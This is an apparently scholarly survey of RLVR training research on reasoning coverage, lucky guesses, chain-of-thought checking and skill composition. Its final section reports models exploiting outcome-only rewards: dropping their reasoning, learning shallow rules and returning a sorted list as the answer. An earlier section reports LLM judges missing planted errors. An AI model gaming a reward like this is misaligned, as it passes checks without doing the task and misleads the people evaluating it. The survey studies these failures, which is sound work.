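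Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the update. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

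The chance that all eight attempts fail is (1 − p)^8. For problems with low success rates, this is very common:

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 with no success | Groups of 32 with no success | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98% | 94% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 72% | 92% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 52% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 19% | nearly 100% |

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. During training, however, 85% of groups of eight attempts at that problem contain no correct answer, so they give the model no signal. If training reduces the success rate to zero, pass@256 on that problem falls from about 0.99 to 0, while pass@1 falls only from 0.02 to 0.

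But a missing signal can't lower a success rate by itself. Yue's model trained on 128 problems per step for 450 steps, which took it through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. If p had stayed at 0.02 for some problem, about four of its 29 groups would have contained a success, and each success would have had a large advantage. So something else must lower p before the rare successes can raise it. The model never trains on the test problems, so any loss there must come from updates on other problems.

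### How practice on one problem harms another

All problems share the model's parameters, so an update on one problem changes the probability of answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this effect. When the model learns from an answer to problem A, the log-probability of an answer to problem B changes by approximately:

learning rate × advantage of A's answer × overlap between the two answers

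The overlap compares the parameter changes that would make each answer more likely. If those changes point in similar directions, the overlap is positive, and reinforcing A's answer also makes B's more likely. If they conflict, the overlap is negative, and B's answer becomes less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 rose. As the model trained on some problems, it assigned less and less probability to correct answers that the base model had written for others. Pass@128 also fell most between the training stages where this interference was greatest.

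This is only a correlation, and both quantities may change during training without one causing the other. A lower probability for the base model's own answers also doesn't necessarily mean a lower success rate, because the trained model may have switched to a different correct answer.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) offers more direct evidence from training on one problem at a time. Hundreds of updates on a single problem raised a model's successes on it from 11 in 16 attempts to 16 in 16, but its successes on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 in 64 to 23 in 64. Such training is extreme, so the effect is probably much smaller with thousands of mixed problems. More than a third of the attempts on the mastered family still succeeded, so this is clearer evidence of lost reliability than of lost coverage.

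Interference should do the most harm to problems that the base model rarely solves. Nguyen and colleagues found that training mostly reinforced success on problems that the base model already solved often. Those problems give the model frequent successes to learn from. Every update also has side effects on the rarely solved problems, but the model seldom solves one of them and so has few successes that could correct the harm.

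### Losses on rarely solved problems

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's success rate to find where the losses fall. They were concentrated on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, where pass@256 was 39 points lower after GRPO training. Zhou sorted the problems using one set of attempts and measured the base model's pass@256 with another. This matters because a problem selected for a lucky success will tend to look worse on a second test even without any training.

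In theory, training can avoid losses like these. In Zhou's simplified model, training that could average over all possible answers would multiply the odds of success on every problem by the same factor. With a factor of 50, a success rate of 0.02 would become about 0.5, although a rate of exactly zero would stay at zero. Zhou therefore attributes the losses to small groups of attempts. When groups are small, other updates can make a rare solution even rarer before it has appeared often enough for the model to learn from it.

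To test this explanation, Zhou ran the base model eight times on each training problem. If all eight attempts at a problem failed, Zhou left out its rewards during training and only penalised the model for drifting from the base model's behaviour. Over three training runs, average pass@1 on the test problems was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO. Pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3%.

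These figures call for caution, and they don't independently confirm Yue's results. Zhou worked alone and tested one family of models. Zhou's first GRPO run has exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks as the run by Yue's group after 150 steps, although Zhou reports 1,000 steps with larger batches. Independent runs would almost never match to the decimal on all four scores. Zhou also counts 201 problems lost overall but 654 lost among the rarely solved ones alone, without explaining the difference. The diagnosis is still plausible, and it fits the arithmetic of small groups.

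*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines where in an answer the narrowing happens. Its main test is Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, often in several ways. The experiments separate the choice of first step from the calculation that follows. Training changed the likelihood of first steps 11 to 16 times as much as that of later steps, and the model could still complete solutions that it now almost never began. Changes aimed at the first step restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without changing pass@1.

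Coverage there means different solutions to the same puzzle, so the result doesn't show that a model can recover problems it no longer solves at all in the same way. If it can, a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, but tend to start its answers in a way that doesn't lead to a solution. That would also help explain why raising the temperature recovered so little.

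### One change seen through both measures

The same training can look like a loss or a gain. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.3 on half of its tasks and 0.02 on the other half. Training raises the rate to 0.8 on the easier half. Among the harder tasks, the rate rises to 0.05 on half of them and falls to 0 on the rest.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 41% |
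| pass@8 | 55% | 58% |
| pass@64 | 86% | 74% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 75% |
| pass^8 | nearly 0 | 8% |
| Chance that a success repeats | 28% | 78% |

On pass@k, the base model overtakes the trained one at 18 attempts. At 256 attempts, training appears to have reduced the number of tasks the model can solve by a quarter. Measured by pass^8, the base model can solve almost no tasks reliably, while the trained model can solve some. Both readings are correct, because training reduced the model's coverage and increased its reliability.

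Yue and colleagues don't report pass^k, but according to the talk, training raised their models' success rates on many problems to between 0.9 and 1. Gains at the high end show up mostly in pass^8.

The choice of measure also determines which training counts as wasted. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a small rise in the success rate p increases pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor is almost zero once p reaches 1/8, so they call further training on such a problem overtraining with respect to pass@256. For pass^k, the factor is k × p^(k−1). At k = 8, it is almost zero when p is 1/8 but about 1.7 when p is 0.8. Training that lifts a success rate above 0.8 therefore adds almost nothing to pass@256 but still improves pass^8 considerably.

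Yuan and colleagues also argue that a model can learn to solve new tasks even as its average pass@256 falls, because the average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. In the toy case, the trained model's pass@256 would still have fallen if it had also learned to solve a few tasks that it couldn't solve before training.

The zeros in the toy case are also an idealisation. If the success rate on the lost tasks had fallen to 0.0001 instead of 0, pass@256 would be 75.6% rather than 75%, a difference that few tests could detect. But with 30,000 attempts at each of those tasks, the model would still solve about 95% of them.

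## Are the base model's rare successes lucky guesses?

The crossover depends on problems that the base model solves only a few times in hundreds of attempts. In mathematics, the checker usually tests only the final answer, so a faulty chain of thought counts as a success if it happens to end in the right number. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base model's rare successes are of this kind. If so, pass@k at large k overstates what the base model could do, and some of the coverage lost in training came from lucky guesses.

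One example is a competition problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which should have led it to 960. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer. In another example, the model added four areas that come to about 522 but gave the total as 588, which was the correct answer to that problem.

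### Guessing on AIME

AIME, the American school competition behind several of the crossover results, is unusually open to this objection because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, so the chance of at least one hit is 6% in 64 attempts, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME24, enough for random guessing to "solve" about 19 of them. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model also solved 19, and its base model solved 23.

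A language model's wrong answers, by contrast, come from failed attempts at the problem, so some numbers turn up often and others hardly ever. This can make a lucky hit less likely. If a model's guesses always fell among the same 100 numbers, and the correct answer was equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the model would have at most a 10% chance of hitting it, however many attempts it made.

But the problem often narrows the range of possible answers. In one AIME24 problem, the task is to find how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. Only 195 residents own a diamond ring, one of the four items, so the answer can't be above 195. If the guesses were random numbers from 0 to 195, 1,024 of them would have a 99.5% chance of including the answer. So the 64% figure could be much too high or much too low, depending on the problem.

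Yue's group tested how easy the problems were to guess by having the 7-billion-parameter base model answer each AIME24 problem many times without any chain of thought. They classed a problem as guessable if the model was occasionally right, in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They removed the 12 guessable problems, out of 30, and kept those the model often answered correctly, assuming these were easy. Some of the occasional successes may have come from memory rather than guessing, but either way the model could sometimes get the answer without writing out any reasoning. The crossover still appeared on the remaining 18 problems, although each problem in such a small set accounts for more than five points of the score.

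### What people found when they read the reasoning

Yue and colleagues also read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. For each model, they took the problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one sound chain among its correct answers:

| Problems with at least one sound chain | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
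| AIME24, without the guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual reasoning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They left out a seventh AIME24 problem for the base model because its solution skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was sound.

The GSM8K result is fairly strong evidence that most of the base model's rare successes there are not lucky guesses. The AIME24 result is much weaker evidence. If the six problems checked are treated as a random sample of hard competition problems, five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The check also excluded the 12 problems on which luck was most likely to matter.

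Comparing the two models is more informative. If luck explained the crossover, unsound successes should come mostly from the base model. Across all three rows, the base model had a sound chain for 36 of 39 problems and the trained model for 34 of 39. The difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the base model depended more on luck.

Readers may also disagree about whether a solution is sound. Yue's group prints a solution to the town problem as an example of the base model's correct reasoning. The model adds the four ownership totals and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is valid, so it seems fair to credit the model with knowing how to solve the problem, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

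In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check solutions from several Llama and Qwen models for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. The annotators ignored minor slips but counted a missing essential step as a flaw. They found flawed solutions on every benchmark, and more of them on harder problems. Flaws were also much more common when any correct answer among the attempts counted, as in pass@k, than when a scoring model had to pick one answer. This supports the general objection to pass@k on AIME. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare base models with versions trained by RLVR, so their results can't show which of the two benefits more from luck.

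### CoT-Pass@K: requiring sound reasoning

Wen's group proposed CoT-Pass@K to make this comparison directly. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. If d of n attempts meet both conditions, the usual pass@k formula gives the estimate, with d in place of the number of correct answers.

At large k, also requiring sound reasoning makes a difference only on problems that the model solves by luck but almost never by sound reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and by luck in another 1%. Half of its successes are lucky, but it is almost certain to produce at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, so its pass@1024 and CoT-Pass@1024 are practically the same.

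Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, the version trained from it by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. The results for CoT-Pass@K varied by benchmark:

- On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model can't have memorised because the competition took place after its training data ended.
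- On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets, there was little difference, because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts.
- On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen's group suggests that this is because Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-32B had practised only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

They also give a theoretical reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even though the checker grades only answers. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of reasoning ends in the correct answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If α is greater than β, sound chains get more reward on average, and GRPO makes them more likely. The proof assumes groups of attempts large enough for the averages to be stable. With eight attempts at a hard problem, the only correct answer may well be lucky. If it is, the update reinforces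 the faulty reasoning behind it. Their training run suggests the process is slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

### Can a model judge the reasoning?

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen's group used a language model as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that was a quarter the size of the models it graded. It judged each solution three times, and the group reported separate results for solutions it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found it fairly reliable.

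Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge and two larger ones on solutions with deliberate errors. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, edited them in four ways, and recorded how often a majority of each judge's verdicts approved them:

| Solution | Wen's judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
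| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Correct answer replaced throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges detected the changed number in the middle. The two larger judges responded strongly to a wrong final answer, but less strongly when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. Such a judge is of little use for CoT-Pass@K, which applies it only to solutions whose answers are already known to be correct.

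The test is harsher than Wen's use of the judge in one respect. Most of the edited solutions were many thousands of tokens long, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps relied on the altered number. A judge could miss one wrong digit in a text that long and still notice that a solution treats a rhombus as a square.

A lenient judge also can't easily explain Wen's result, because leniency helps the base model. If a model has ten lucky answers to a problem and the judge wrongly approves each with probability 0.3, the judge will approve at least one 97% of the time. To create a false gap at k = 1,024, the judge would have to reject every sound solution the base model wrote to some problems. This could happen if the base model had only a few correct answers to a problem and wrote them in a terse style that the judge tended to reject. Taşaltı and colleagues leave open whether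 Wen's judge bases its verdicts on a solution's form or its content, so this remains a real possibility.

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much requiring the judge's approval changes the score. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family used in most of the crossover experiments. The gap was 4.1 points for newer small models, and zero on all four benchmarks tested for one new base model, Qwen3.5-9B. On AIME, each Qwen2.5 model reached a correct answer without any approved reasoning on two to six problems out of 30, which is about as large as the base model's four-problem lead on Yue's AIME24 list. But the further-trained Qwen2.5 models had about as many of these unapproved successes as the base models, so excluding those successes wouldn't necessarily remove the lead. They didn't repeat Wen's comparison between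 a base model and its RLVR-trained version.

### Cover@τ: requiring a minimum success rate

Another way to deal with lucky guesses is to ignore tasks that a model solves too rarely. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, proposed Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of tasks with p ≥ τ) / (number of tasks)

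Cover@0.2, for example, counts the tasks that a model solves in at least one attempt in five.

Pass@k and pass^k are both weighted averages of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

pass^k = ∫ kτ^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Dragoi and colleagues prove the first formula, and the same argument gives the second. Each attempt can be treated as drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with success if the number is below p. At least one of k attempts succeeds if the smallest of the k numbers is below p, and all k succeed if the largest is below p. Pass@k is therefore the average of Cover@τ over many draws, using the smallest number as the threshold τ, and pass^k is the same average using the largest. For k = 8, the smallest number averages 0.11 and the largest 0.89. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve.

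At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight in pass@k falls on success-rate thresholds below 0.0045. Coverage at that k therefore depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model solves at least once in a few hundred or a few thousand attempts.

Dragoi's group uses a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values to show what this can hide. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Random guesses among the 30 values would almost certainly solve them all within a few hundred attempts at each. On a harder version of the set, the base model led the trained ones at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025.

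The threshold can also change which training method looks best. In one experiment, Dragoi and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on integrals. Besides GRPO, they used PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and KL-Cov, which limits how quickly the model becomes certain of its choices:

| | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
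| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO scores highest on pass@1 and Cover@0.2 but at least seven points below the other two methods on Cover@0.8. It left 17% of the problems with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 4% for PPO. Another training run could easily reverse the small difference between PPO and KL-Cov, but GRPO's pattern of results differs more clearly from theirs.

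Cover@τ doesn't show whether a rare success was lucky. With τ = 0.2, it excludes a sound solution that appears once in 100 attempts along with lucky guesses, and it would count yes-or-no questions that a model answered by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that it is based only on final answers, and suggest combining it with a check on the reasoning. To exclude guessing, an evaluator has to set τ above the rate at which guesses could succeed, which is 0.001 for uniform guesses on AIME but higher when the problem narrows the range of plausible answers.

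### How much of the crossover is luck?

Luck could explain much of the crossover on AIME math problems. The answers are easy to hit by chance in 1,024 attempts, the base model's lead is only a few problems, and in Wen's experiment the lead disappeared once the reasoning also had to be sound. Yue's hand checks are evidence against luck, but they covered very few AIME problems. Without human checks of both models' solutions to the same problems, AIME results are weak evidence that training removes abilities.

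Luck is a much less likely explanation on the other mathematics benchmarks. The base model produced at least one sound solution to nearly all of the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points in Yue's tests. Wen's group tested a different trained model on Minerva and found no benefit from training, even with CoT-Pass@K.

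Guessing explains very little of the base model's rare successes in programming. Yue and colleagues point out that passing a full set of unit tests by guesswork is nearly impossible. Even if each test had only two possible outputs, random guesses would pass 20 tests about once in a million attempts. The checker also runs the program itself, so a program that works is a solution whatever reasoning came before it. A wrong program can pass incomplete tests, but this is a different problem from guessing a number. The crossover still appeared on all three programming benchmarks that Yue's group used.

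Base models don't always catch up in programming, however. Wen and colleagues report that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron found a lasting advantage for their trained model on a later version of LiveCodeBench, one of those three benchmarks. The developers concluded that their base model had probably been guessing on the mathematics problems where it caught up. That may be true of their model, but it can't explain why Yue's base models also caught up in programming.

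## Can training make solvable what the base model never solved?

AceReason-Nemotron's lasting lead in programming is a sign that reinforcement learning may sometimes do more than help a model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. In several studies, researchers have tested this directly by finding problems on which the base model fails every time, training the model, and counting how many of those problems it can then solve. Some of the results are hard to distinguish from luck and others are fairly convincing, depending mostly on how much the success rate rose.

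### What a run of failures rules out

A base model that fails all 512 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of up to about 0.6%, by the 3/n rule. The limit is 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. So "never solved" means only that the success rate is probably below some known figure.

Good evidence of expansion therefore requires a trained model whose success rate is clearly above that figure. Suppose the base model fails all 256 attempts and the trained model succeeds once in 256. This is almost no evidence of expansion, because if training had left the success rate unchanged, the single success would have been equally likely to fall in either batch. If the trained model instead succeeds 150 times, luck cannot explain the difference.

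Yuan, Chen and colleagues give the general calculation in their overtraining study. If training hasn't changed the success rate and the two batches contain c successes in total, the chance that all of them fall in the trained model's batch is C(256, c) / C(512, c). This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3% for five and less than 1% for seven.

### New successes during ordinary training

Yuan and his co-authors applied this test to their own training run. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 test problems. After two passes through the training problems, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once, but it solved 43 of those 70 exactly once and only three five times or more. By the end of the run, after 20 passes, it solved 38 of the 265, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

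The base model would have solved some of the 70 with more attempts and no training. On these benchmarks, it solved about 38 more problems with 256 attempts than with 128. The gain from each doubling was shrinking on the largest benchmark, so another 256 attempts might have solved roughly 30 of the 265. On that estimate, the model after two passes of training did about twice as well as a rerun of the base model would have, while the model at the end of training did hardly better than a rerun. Actually running the base model again would have answered the question much better than my rough estimate can.

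The study's claim that training adds some abilities while removing others may be right, but its evidence for the removals is much stronger. Of the 152 lost problems, the base model solved 32 at least five times. At the end of training, the model solved three of the new problems that often.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed. A model learns nothing from such problems under ordinary GRPO, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1. This makes the model less likely to repeat those answers and moves probability to others, some of which may be correct. The training raised pass@256 above the base model's on two of the harder benchmarks.

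Their full method gives most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. It raised pass@1 by 8.6 to 12.7 points on the three larger benchmarks. Pass@256 rose by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 on Minerva, and didn't change on OlympiadBench. It rose by 10 points on AIME 2025, but that is only three problems, and a model can sometimes guess the answers. The method seems good at preserving coverage while making the model more reliable. It is much less clear whether it adds coverage, especially as each result comes from a single training run.

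### Mazes that the base model couldn't read

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, report a much larger change. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, pictures of small mazes and asked for the moves from start to finish (up, down, left or right). An answer counted only if it matched the correct path exactly. They trained the model with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of one to five steps, then tested it on paths of up to ten:

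| Steps in path | Base pass@1 | Base pass@1024 | Trained pass@1 | Trained pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 69% | 61.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 17% | 29.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.6% | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luck in sampling can't explain the five-step result. The scores at k = 1,024 are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test used 100 mazes of each length. If so, the base model failed all of its roughly 100,000 attempts at five-step mazes, and its average success rate there was probably below 0.003%, compared with 7.6% for the trained model. Training had included five-step mazes, but the trained model also made smaller gains at six and seven steps, lengths that were not in the training data.

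The base model's score of zero is far worse than random guessing would produce. Someone who wrote down five random directions would be right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and so would solve about 63% of these mazes given 1,024 tries at each. On one-step mazes, the base model scored 26.3% with one attempt, 70% with four and 91% with eight, about the same as the 25%, 68% and 90% expected from guessing randomly among four directions. So it apparently couldn't read the mazes at all, and on longer ones it must have kept writing answers that had no chance of being right, perhaps because they were too short.

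This makes the trained model's progress more impressive in one way, since it learned a task at which the base model did no better than guessing. But it also undermines the conclusion Shen and colleagues draw from the base model's score of zero. They write that valid paths were effectively absent from the base model's search space, so no amount of sampling would help. A prompt that only got the base model to write five moves might have given it a pass@1024 above 60% by luck, without improving its ability to read mazes.

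Their reward also differed from ordinary RLVR. A wrong answer earned partial credit for the correct moves before its first mistake, so the model could still learn from a group of eight failures if some were better than others. This probably explains how training could start on mazes the model never solved. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce expansion when the checker gives partial credit, which is often unavailable in mathematics because nobody has marked the intermediate steps.

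Shen and colleagues also tested the trained model on real maps, without further training. On maps of hiking trails, a score for route length, where 1 is the shortest possible route, improved from 2.29 to 1.47. Accuracy on long questions about transit maps rose from 6.0% to 7.5%. The model had clearly learned something that carried over, but these are average scores, which sharpening would also raise.

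### Worked solutions from a teacher

When a model never solves a problem, another approach is to show it how to solve a few similar ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round they made 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model barely solved or just failed to solve. They trained it to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 such problems, and then ran ordinary GRPO.

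They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Counting each problem once per model, the base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the three rounds, the trained models solved 226 of these but failed on about 38 others that the base models had solved. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count 86 problems that the base model never solved, but its pass@256 scores imply about 53. Without that model the result is 173 out of 452, which is still large. Another of the "base" models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned long chains of thought from a stronger model, yet its pass@1 on MATH500 was only 15%, against 50% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length,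 probably stopped it from finishing its answers. Some of its "unsolved" problems may therefore have been well within its ability, and training may have taught it to reach an answer sooner.

The title also credits reinforcement learning with the gain, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of imitating the teacher's solutions. Cai and colleagues compare the whole procedure with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with imitation alone. Kim's group found that distillation raises coverage when it gives the student new knowledge, and a small number of well-chosen solutions might provide some. Even so, each model received only 60 to 103 solutions. If the result holds up, the limits Yue and colleagues found may take little outside help to overcome in practice.

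The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely between models in this study, even though the average change was close to zero. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on MATH500 from 74% to 55%.

### How sharper steps can solve longer problems

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of solving the problem is then the per-step accuracy multiplied by itself 20 times:

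| Accuracy per step | Success rate | pass@1024 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 0.1% | nearly 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 4% | nearly 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 56% | nearly 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 0.9 | 12% | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | nearly 100% | 20% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.5 to 0.9 is only sharpening, because the model could already do every step half the time. But it raises the success rate on the whole problem from one in a million to 12%. An evaluator who made 1,024 attempts before training and 1,024 after would almost certainly see no successes before and many after. Pass^8 would barely change, since eight successes in a row require steps that almost never fail.

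*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument with four invented systems of algebra that are unlikely to have appeared in a model's original training. One is a simplified cipher machine with three rotors. To combine two settings, the model treats each letter as a number from 0 to 25 and adds the settings position by position, going back to A after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems involve coded movements along a line, sequences of knitting instructions, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

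The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, for 100 updates, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On that 22.6%, their average success rate was about 60%. The base model's success rate on a chain it failed 128 times is probably below 2.3%, so luck can't explain a rise to 60%, as it might explain the gains in the overtraining study. This seems to me the clearest evidence so far that training can expand what a model can solve.

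Wang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the steps before it. The product of these accuracies predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This fits the theory, though not perfectly. The product was near zero for several of the Llama and Gemma base models, so much of their gain must have come from learning the operations rather than sharpening skills they already had.

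The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly kept their skills. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an objective that rewards average performance across all problems, so a model can lose one skill and still improve its average.

They cite other controlled studies, by Yuan's, Cheng's and Park's groups, which also found that reinforcement learning let models combine skills in ways the base model couldn't. Park's group used Countdown, the number puzzle from the earlier discussion of lost first steps.

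### Is that a new ability?

There is a good case that it can. A teacher wouldn't say that a student who gets each line of a 20-line calculation right half the time can do the calculation. On Jaster's success view, a success rate of one in a million is too low to count as an ability in almost any context, while 12% may be high enough in some. Users will also find that the trained model does something the base model didn't do, however many attempts they were willing to pay for.

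The argument for no is that the base model could already do every step. If a checker could mark each step separately, the base model could retry each one until it got it right. That would take two tries per step on average, or about 40 for the whole problem, compared with a million attempts at the full problem. A model that needs only a checker to solve the problem doesn't seem to lack any knowledge of how to solve it. Harding and Sharadin's suggestion about small amounts of training also supports this answer, since 100 updates on single operations were enough to get the model to do the longer chains.

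I think both answers are right, because they are about different tasks. The model became able to carry out the whole calculation without learning any new step. The same training can therefore sharpen the steps a model already had and expand the range of problems it can solve. Researchers who ask whether RLVR adds abilities need to say which task they mean, and doing so resolves much of the disagreement.

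Some problems, though, are hard because of a single step. A 20-step problem might have 19 routine steps and a last one that needs an idea the model produces once in a million attempts. Raising accuracy on each routine step from 0.9 to 1 would make the model about seven times as likely to solve the problem, but its success rate would still be only one in a million. Competition mathematics contains many problems of this kind, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw so little expansion there. Their models were also trained on whole problems, so a step could improve only through problems that the model sometimes solved.

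Multiplying the accuracies of individual steps also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If a model misunderstands the rules half the time and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise gets every step right, its accuracy is 50% both at each step and on the whole problem. The more its errors cluster like this, the less improvements at each step compound.

### Better answers without better solutions

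A higher score on new problems can come from a shortcut. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested for this with two kinds of puzzle where each problem has one best solution, so they could check the solution as well as the final number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding only the number, and sampled 256 attempts at each test problem. The test problems differed in length from the training problems.

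In the scheduling puzzle, the model gets a list of activities with start and finish times and has to choose as many as possible without any overlap. When only the number of activities is checked, the base model's pass@256 is close to 100% and the trained model's is slightly lower, which looks like the familiar crossover. But the number is never above 16, so a model that guesses will soon hit it. Checking the exact list of activities is a better test, and on the same attempts it gives a pass@256 of 14% for the base model and 64% for the trained model.

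The result was nearly the opposite in the other puzzle, which asks for the longest rising sequence of numbers that a solver can pick out of a list without changing their order. Training made the model's most common answer for the length more accurate, but its scores for finding the sequence itself fell below the base model's. Within a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short final answers. A small reward for keeping the expected format brought the reasoning text back, but the sequences stayed poor.

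Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned shallow rules for estimating the length. As further evidence, they show that a statistical model can predict the trained model's answers from features of the list, explaining 74% of the variation, but can't predict the base model's at all. I don't find this very persuasive, because some of the features come from patience sorting, a standard method that gives the exact length. A model that solved every problem properly would therefore be just as predictable. The poor sequences are much better evidence of a shortcut.

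The choice of reward made a big difference. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact sequence instead of its length, the model's most common sequence was right on 42% of the problems, up from about 8%. Sorting activities by finish time is the first step of the best method for scheduling, but a model rewarded only for sorting gave the sorted list as its answer and scored almost zero. After 30 updates with this reward, switching back to the ordinary reward no longer helped, even on the training problems.

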